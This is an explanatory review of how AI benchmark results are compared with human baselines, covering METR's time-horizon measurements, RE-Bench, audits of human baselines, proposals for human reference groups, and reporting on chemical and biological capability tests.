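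*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing the model's curve with the human one. GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, and less reliable on longer ones. This comparison is closer to what most people mean by matching humans, since it doesn't require models to reach 50% on tasks where people don't. However, it depends heavily on the human failures that METR trusts least. If more of the people who left long tasks had stayed and finished, the curves would cross at a shorter task length. The human curve also implies a 3% success rate on month-long tasks, but no task in the set was nearly that long.

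### Estimated times for the longest tasks

As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, which are the most expensive to time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the set from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had human times that were measured rather than estimated, compared with 6 of the original 14.

The revision changed some results considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. The models were the same, so these changes came mostly from the choice of tasks and from chance.

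A METR analysis from March 2026 compared estimated and measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the best available value, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. A single person's measured time was not much better, with 80% within a factor of three. These errors also create a bias, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated. According to the analysis, correcting for this bias might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although the correction is very uncertain. Counting the failed human runs would raise the horizon instead.

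Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says she doesn't take the specific number literally, even though she works at METR. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate falls to about seven hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The set has no task longer than 30 hours, and a model that solves almost everything has too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

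In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) set out METR's current position that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Completion time is a less useful measure for such tasks because someone first has to decide whether the work is good enough to count as finished.

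### Disputes about the human times

Critics disagree about whether METR's human times are too short or too long. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that most of the measured times are too short, because people could drop tasks and effectively had to stop after eight hours. If one task takes people one to ten hours and another takes one to 100, the successful runs under eight hours will look about the same for both. METR's researchers largely accept this point, since they also expect their time estimates for long tasks to be too low.

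The contributor trusts the estimated times even less. Nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest, but METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Removing all the tasks with estimated times hardly changed the contributor's version of the trend, which is good evidence that the estimates did not create it. In the comments, one of the paper's authors replied that METR would have liked measured times for every task, but had already spent over $150,000 on human runs. The evidence is less reassuring for newer models. In 2025, models failed most of the longest tasks whatever their exact length, but results on those tasks now largely determine the leading models'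 horizons.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too long, partly because of how the baseliners were paid. HCAST's baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more. Those who succeeded also got a bonus equal to half their hourly rate for the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus equal to the full rate for that time. METR did not comment for the article.

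At $80 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, the bonuses would be $160 for succeeding and $320 for being fastest. Someone who wastes an hour earns an extra $80, but could spend that hour on another task and earn the same $80 plus a chance at another bonus. Hourly pay would therefore be a serious problem mainly if people had no other task to move on to. Kwa and colleagues worry instead that people moved on too soon. METR could settle the question by randomly assigning people an hourly rate or a fixed fee for the same tasks.

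The evidence is better for Witkin's objection that the baseliners were new to the work. METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. There were only four such comparisons, and one of the contractors' fixes still needed changes before METR could use it, but the difference is too large to ignore.

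METR replies that a two-hour task means two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. The few results on its own code fit this interpretation. One job took the maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than 90. Models failed it in all of about 30 runs, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 90-minute one.

Witkin also objects that METR found most of these people through its employees' professional networks, and that about three successful runs per task can't represent software engineers in general, let alone humanity. METR describes the participants as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. Kwa and colleagues think the participants are probably much better than the average engineer. That would shorten the times, but their unfamiliarity with the projects would lengthen them,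 and nobody knows whether these effects cancel out.

METR has more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. If every task length is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the error may grow with the length of the task, because specialists save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose METR's lengths are right for one-minute tasks but eight times too long for eight-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. A doubling time of seven months would then be about ten and a half months. An error of this kind could therefore slow the trend substantially, but even at this size it would leave growth exponential.

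### When the ranking depends on the time allowed

In most HCAST tasks, people work until they reach a target. RE-Bench instead gives everyone a fixed time and scores how far they get. Its tasks are open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster or repairing a damaged language model, so scores can keep rising as solutions improve.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark on which the ranking of human experts and AI agents depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are now obsolete, but the choice of time limit still matters when designing a comparison.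 A study with only the two-hour results would have reported a clear win for AI, and one with only the 32-hour results would have reported a clear win for people.

Counting only the best of several attempts favours whoever has more varied results. Suppose four experts score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.1, and a model scores 0.7 in each of four runs. The model beats the experts' average of 0.6 but not their best score of 1.1.

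Newer results suggest that the experts' narrow lead at eight hours has disappeared on several of these tasks. For its time horizons, METR counts a RE-Bench run as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In 2025, o3 did so in 40% of its runs. METR's March 2026 analysis gives these success rates for two later models:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
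|---|---|---|
| Turn a small language model into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get a model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a damaged language model | 50% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only a few runs, and the tasks are public, although Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The people could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than they would have been without them, which would make the model's results more impressive. But a model that reaches the experts' average in every run doesn't necessarily beat the best of four experts, as the example with a score of 0.7 shows, so these figures don't show whether the model or the experts would do better with 32 hours.

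A recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a similar design to compare people working with different AI assistants. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This calculation required tracking scores over time, since the final scores alone would only have shown which group did better. Because everyone in these groups had an assistant, the speed-up does not show whether people or models are better on their own.

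### What a time horizon means for jobs

An eight-hour horizon describes how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and it doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for a working day. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR gives three reasons why such a horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs: the human times are for people who don't know the project, the tasks are mostly about software, and they are much tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, and the requirements don't change partway through. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

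Half of the attempts at tasks of that length also fail, and someone has to check each attempt to find the failures. Maintainers at METR needed an average of 3.5 minutes to review an attempted fix to their code. If a model's fixes are right half the time, and the maintainer catches every failure and redoes those jobs by hand, a job that normally takes the maintainer 20 minutes would take an average of 13.5 minutes, including review. A five-minute job would take an average of six. But a contractor might need more than an hour for that five-minute job, and METR would then count it as a task of more than an hour. According to METR, some work is also worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

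Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* adds that real tasks are hard to separate from one another. An engineer's ten-minute fix may depend on a conversation from last week and affect what a colleague does tomorrow. If explaining all this to a model takes 15 minutes, the engineer saves no time by delegating the fix, even if the model can do it.

Testing models on real work avoids some of these problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One small research organisation can't represent all employers, and a model can save a lot of time without meeting that standard. To measure the saving, an employer would have to time its staff on their usual work with and without the model,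 including the time they spend instructing the model and checking and fixing its output.

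## Audits of human baselines and the question of which humans

Many published benchmarks have no human results, and others barely describe the people who took the test, so readers often don't know whom a model is being compared with. Several research groups have checked how common these gaps are, and others have proposed which people "human-level" should refer to.

### What the audits found

Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines and applied it to 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-authored, lists some of the faults: small samples, samples of whoever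 was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

Any of these can change the conclusion of a comparison between a model and people. For example, if a model answers all 1,000 questions in a benchmark and people answer only 50, the model may score lower just because the other 950 were harder. But someone who applies a checklist to published papers can't always tell whether the researchers skipped a step or just didn't mention it, so some of the 115 baselines may be better than they look.

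Wei and colleagues studied existing human baselines, but most benchmarks have none. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. The reviewers recorded a human baseline 146 times and none 305 times. These counts total six more than the number of papers, but the share with a baseline is about a third either way. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

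The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging whether a paper contains a human baseline is presumably easier than answering most of the other questions, such as whether a definition is contested.

People may have been tested on a benchmark's material even if its paper reports no human baseline. Bean and colleagues checked whether each benchmark's paper presented human results, but 38% of the benchmarks used human exams or other existing material, for which results may exist elsewhere. Some benchmarks also don't need a human baseline, such as those that only rank models or test whether a program returns the right rows from a database.

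Without human data, however, a benchmark cannot show that a model resembles people. Ying and colleagues found a surprising number of benchmarks that claim to measure human-like performance but include no human data.

Other benchmark makers assume people would find their questions easy. Kelly and colleagues checked this assumption for Humanity's First Exam. They gave each of 315 draft questions to four people who had not written or reviewed it and could use only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. These people's answers were correct 80.3% of the time on the draft questions and 90.8% of the time on the questions the researchers kept. An assumed human score near 100% would have been about 20 points too high for the draft questions.

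### Who the humans are

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on many well-known benchmarks. Some of them show how little the word "human" specifies:

| Benchmark | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | Crowd workers | 34.5% |
| | Experts, as estimated by the benchmark's authors | 89.8% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
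| | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | People with or pursuing PhDs in other fields | 21.9% |
| | Experts in the field, from the original study | 81.2% |
| | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
| HellaSwag, everyday common sense | Majority vote of five crowd workers | 95.6% |

On GPQA Diamond, a model that scored 75% would be far ahead of well-educated people from outside the field, slightly ahead of OpenAI's experts and behind the benchmark's original experts. A headline could accurately report any of these comparisons. The choice of human group stops affecting whether a model beats the baseline once the model outscores every group. Romero and colleagues put the best models at 85% to 88%.

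GPQA Diamond includes only questions that experts had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong, which helps explain why the outsiders scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same selection probably inflated the original experts' score, which may be why OpenAI's experts, who were new to the questions, scored more than 11 points lower.

The HellaSwag figure is the accuracy of a group's majority vote, not of an individual. If five people each answer 82% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be correct 95.6% of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so individual accuracy was probably higher than 82%, though still below the group's.

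Individuals within one group also differ. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four annotators had success rates from 60% to 89% on their first attempt at unmodified website tasks. On a repeat attempt, the range narrowed to 74% to 86%. The annotators did not necessarily do the same tasks, so differences between tasks may explain part of the spread. Even so, a team that hired only one of these annotators could have published a first-attempt baseline as low as 60% or as high as 89%.

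Researchers who use archived data may not know who the people were. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) compared models with trainees on an online course about shipping dangerous goods. The trainees averaged 88.4%. Scores below the pass mark of 75% were missing from the data the researchers could model, so they fitted a curve to the rest, estimated that 21% of people belonged below the mark, and corrected the average to 83.8%. The correction depends on the shape of the curve they assumed. They couldn't correct for people taking the test straight after reading the course material, or find out how many were newcomers and how many were experienced staff renewing a certificate. The researchers warn against using the figure as an estimate of how well people comply with the rules at work.

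Burnell and colleagues propose comparing models with a standard group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (the equivalent of American high school). They want the sample to include a wide range of people and to reflect the knowledge that people acquire through education and adult life. People and models would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools.

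The researchers would then report what percentage of the sample a model outperforms on each of ten abilities, such as attention, memory and social cognition, rather than comparing averages. A model could be at the 99th percentile for one ability and the 20th for another, which an overall score would hide. For a very high standard, Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

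A representative sample of adults seems a good baseline for general abilities but would be a poor one for specialist work. Such a sample would presumably do no better on GPQA Diamond than the PhD-level outsiders did, so beating 99% of it would be little evidence that a model can do a chemist's job.

### A scale for the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to use everyone on Earth as the reference group. They propose to describe each test item by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and to turn that share into a level:

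L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2, and so on. A model's abilities could be placed on the same scale, and scores from different benchmarks would then be comparable even if no person had taken some of the tests.

One item in their data, from the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his steps. In the PISA sample, 19% of students solved it. If the same share of the world could do so, its level would be −log₁₀(0.19) = 0.72. If only 5% could, the level would be 1.30. (The paper also uses a version of the formula that gives values half a level higher.)

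Nobody has tested the world's population on this item, so Romero and colleagues give a language model the question, the answer, the 19% and a description of the students, and ask it to estimate the worldwide rate. The model is supposed to allow for age, access to education, forgetting after school, health and language.

To see how well this works, they gave models the success rates of a subgroup, such as women or younger people, and had them predict the rates for everyone who took the test. The true rates were known. ICAR is a set of public reasoning tests, and TIMSS is an international test of school mathematics and science:

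| | Average error of the models' predictions | Correlation between predicted and true rates | Correlation if the subgroup's rates are left unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 percentage points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 percentage points | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.83 |

On ICAR the models reduced the error, which averaged 6.8 points when the rates were left unadjusted. On TIMSS their predictions tracked the true rates less closely than the raw subgroup figures did, so the raw figures were a better guide to which questions are hard. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the more varied content and the differences between countries, and they expect better models to close the gap. But an adjustment to the whole world has to handle differences between countries.

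The validation was also easier than the real task, because every subgroup was part of the group whose results the models had to predict. Going from a test's participants to all of humanity requires much more extrapolation. About three quarters of the people in ICAR's original sample lived in the United States, and their average age was 26. There is also no true worldwide figure to check the result against.

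An obvious objection is that language models are helping to build the scale that will measure language models. Romero and colleagues answer that a unit can be arbitrary and still useful. People could define the foot as the average length of human feet and then measure tables with it. This reply works only if the error is the same everywhere. A foot that is 5% too long makes every table look shorter by the same proportion, but the TIMSS results suggest that the models' error varies from item to item. The researchers also warn that the models have Western and English-speaking biases, and that errors grow with cultural distance.

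An earlier framework sorted the demands of test items into levels from 0 to 5 for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, roughly assuming that each level divides the success rate by ten. Romero and colleagues compared those levels with estimated worldwide success rates and found that the divisor was about 32 for task length, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it was about 1, so people did about as well on supposedly hard items as on easy ones. The scale's formula uses the divisor as its base, which can't be 1, so the comprehension levels need new definitions.

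Even a perfect measurement of the world's population might not give the comparison people want. Romero and colleagues point out that the population includes babies and people with dementia, so a model could reach the "human level" more easily than it could match healthy, educated adults. They see the population as a way to fix the scale, and one could then place students, nurses or engineers on it.

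### Human groups on a scale built for models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab worked in the opposite direction. Romero and colleagues place test items on a scale defined by people, while the Lab placed people on a scale defined by AI models. It used a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The Lab added groups of people to the data as if each group were another model:

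| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The order looks right only because the Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for AI for a long time, and nobody had given them the hard science questions. Their success where models fail therefore raised their ranking. When the Lab filled in the missing scores with its own guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

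The Lab's reason for removing those benchmarks is sound, since a single scale can't represent two kinds of difficulty that rank people and models differently. But the sensible order of the groups is partly a result of removing them, so it isn't strong evidence for the method.

Most groups also have scores on only two to four benchmarks, and the testing conditions varied widely. The committee's score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, is the share of problems that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours with internet access. For the hardest level of MATH, the Lab used the PhD student's and the medallist's scores across all levels, which probably overstates how well both would do there.

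A reader of the Lab's post objected that average people, skilled generalists and experts all still have jobs, so models can't have overtaken them in any ordinary sense. The Lab replied that its claim covers only closed technical questions, on which real experts with limited time scored lower than the leading models. That is fair, though readers can easily take a label such as "domain expert level" in the broader sense.

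### What developers report about dangerous capabilities

A missing baseline is more serious when a developer uses a test to judge whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model scores well below experts, the developer may conclude that the model can't provide that help. Readers can check that conclusion only if they know who the experts were and how they scored.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for such tests, calls for details of who the people were, how they scored, and how the testers elicited their performance. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another comparison. All of this must be in the report on the model so that outsiders can find the evidence in one place. A baseline reported only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. Grades under the standard reflect only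 the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed baseline by describing it fully.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all also worked on STREAM, graded three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. On their best-scoring tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 5 of 19. These totals cover all kinds of criteria, not just those on human baselines.

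Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added other researchers' published expert scores. The model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, and this comparison gives a very different impression of the risk.

But in one of the added baselines, for a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, the experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. Reed and colleagues note this difference, and report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer, but 35% and 44% when they had to select all the correct ones. Gemini's lead on that test may therefore come from the easier format.

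The three reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether developers follow it. Grading reports from 2026 in the same way would show this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a much wider audit, which suggests that documentation in general is still poor. The audit covers about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks, and the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for. It doesn't assess human baselines separately.

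The biology benchmark *ABC-Bench* (2026) shows that detailed reporting on human participants is feasible. It states that its experts had a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology or cloning, and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The researchers checked their CVs, took screenshots while they worked, and compared their answers with AI output to catch cheating. These details let a reader spot possible weaknesses, such as the incentive that a flat fee gives people to finish quickly.

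### The case for having no human baseline

Some researchers leave out a human baseline on purpose. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, which has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model from scratch. To pass, a spreadsheet must have every final answer right and break only a few of up to 126 rules on matters such as clear labels and formulas that a colleague can check. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

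Their argument against a human pass rate has three parts:

1. A pass mark should reflect what the work requires, not how often some group of people achieves it. A spreadsheet with a wrong valuation is useless even if most analysts would have made the same mistake.
2. A human pass rate depends on how experienced the people are, how long they have, and whether a colleague reviews their work first. No setting is the obviously correct one, and different settings could produce very different rates.
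3. Even for one setting, a reliable rate would need several qualified people per task, which is expensive.

Poeltl and colleagues cite model solutions written by finance experts and the tasks that agents already pass as evidence that the standard is attainable. They also give each task a difficulty level and an estimate of how long a person would need.

The first point is right for anyone deciding whether to accept a particular spreadsheet, but a pass mark also involves arbitrary choices. Poeltl and colleagues acknowledge that experts set their scoring weights by judgment, and they also had to decide how many broken rules to tolerate. Such choices can change the results considerably. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests agents that build websites, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 lowered the average pass rate from 58% to 45%.

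Rankings are less sensitive to the choice of pass mark. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, tried pass marks from 75% to 95% and found that the order of the agents hardly changed up to 90%. A pass mark chosen by judgment is therefore good enough for ranking agents, but a figure like 16% can't be interpreted without knowing the pass mark.

Poeltl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents fall short of the quality that professional settings demand. They may well be right, but their data don't show how often professionals meet that standard. If experienced analysts passed 90% of the tasks on their own, 16% would be a very poor result for an agent. If they passed 20%, agents would be close to ordinary practice, and the benchmark's standard would be that of work reviewed several times. The reference solutions can't show how often analysts would pass on their own,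 because those solutions also went through such review, and the researchers modified them where necessary to show that a spreadsheet can satisfy each rule.

The objection about arbitrary settings also applies to the time estimates, which go up to 33 hours for a person with at least three years of experience. Poeltl and colleagues had to choose what kind of person to assume for those estimates, and they stated their choice. They could do the same for a pass rate, or report pass rates for two levels of experience. A large difference between the two rates would be useful for an employer to know.

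The labor required is the most serious obstacle, but a baseline doesn't have to cover every task. If three analysts each did the same ten tasks, at ten hours per task, they would need 300 hours in total, about a seventh of the 2,095 hours spent developing the benchmark. With so few people and tasks, the result would be imprecise, but probably good enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 90% one.
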